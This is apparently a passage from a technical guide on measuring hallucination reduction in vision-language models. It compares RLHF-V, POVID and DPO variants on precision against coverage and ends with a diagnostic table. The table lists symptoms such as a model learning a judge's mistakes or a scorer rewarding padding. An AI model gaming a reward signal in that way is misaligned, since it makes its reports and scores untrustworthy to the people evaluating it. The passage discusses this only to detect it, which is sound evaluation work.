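A model can reduce its errors by saying less, so a test should measure coverage as well as count errors. In Amirloo and colleagues' tests, training on the full RLHF-V dataset gave a better score from a judge that saw the image than training on POVID did (3.26 against 3.07). But RLHF-V also lowered the share of known objects the model mentioned from 68.1% to 64.3%, and its general helpfulness score from 80.9 to 70.6. POVID raised the share of objects to 73.5%, with a much smaller loss of helpfulness. The better dataset depends on whether the builder wants short answers with few errors or full descriptions.

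The same method can affect coverage differently in different models. Wang and colleagues modified DPO to also train the model to prefer the original image over a cropped one. For LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of AMBER answers with a hallucination from 34.7% to 24.5%, and coverage rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.4. For Bunny, the share fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but coverage dropped from 75.6 to 67.4.

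Lim and colleagues' 13B model shows the risk of relying on the main benchmark. Training reduced its AMBER hallucination rate from 31.0% to 17.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.3 to 40.4. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%, and its MME score for reading text in images fell from 132.5 to 72.5. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model had become too conservative, which would fit the loss of coverage.

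Precision and coverage for the whole answer don't fully show whether a model has become more accurate, because early claims are often easier than later ones. Suppose a reference contains 25 facts. Before training, a model makes 20 claims, and 16 are true. After training, it makes 10, and 9 are true. Errors fall from four to one and precision rises from 80% to 90%, while coverage drops from 64% to 36%. If nine of the first ten claims in the old answer were also true, the model has only learned to stop sooner.

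To check whether the new model is more accurate or just gives shorter answers, a builder can cut both models' answers after the same number of claims and compare them. A better test is to ask each model for short, medium and long descriptions of the same images, then compare precision at equal coverage. Training has worked if the new model is more precise at the same coverage. If its short answers only match the old model's short answers in precision and coverage, asking the old model for shorter descriptions would have worked as well.

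| Symptom after training | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow and precision falls | The scorer rewards detail, or omissions count too heavily | Audit the pairs in which people preferred the less detailed answer |
| Answers grow but the number of claims doesn't | The scorer rewards padding or a certain style | Count repeated phrases and sentences with nothing to verify |
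| Answers shrink and errors fall | The labels favour saying less | Compare precision at equal coverage, then train on length-matched pairs |
| The judge's score rises but human ratings don't | The model has learned the scorer's mistakes | Have people mark false claims, and use a judge from another family |
| A text-only judge reports more errors and an image-seeing judge fewer | The reference omits true details | Look for the disputed details in the image |
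| Training without images works equally well | The pairs teach preferences about wording | Look for differences in style between chosen and rejected answers |
| Random pairs work as well as filtered ones | The scores are too noisy, or the filter keeps too few pairs | Audit more labels and try a looser threshold |
| Hallucination falls but general ability falls too | Training went too far, or the prompts were too narrow | Stop earlier, raise β or add more varied prompts |
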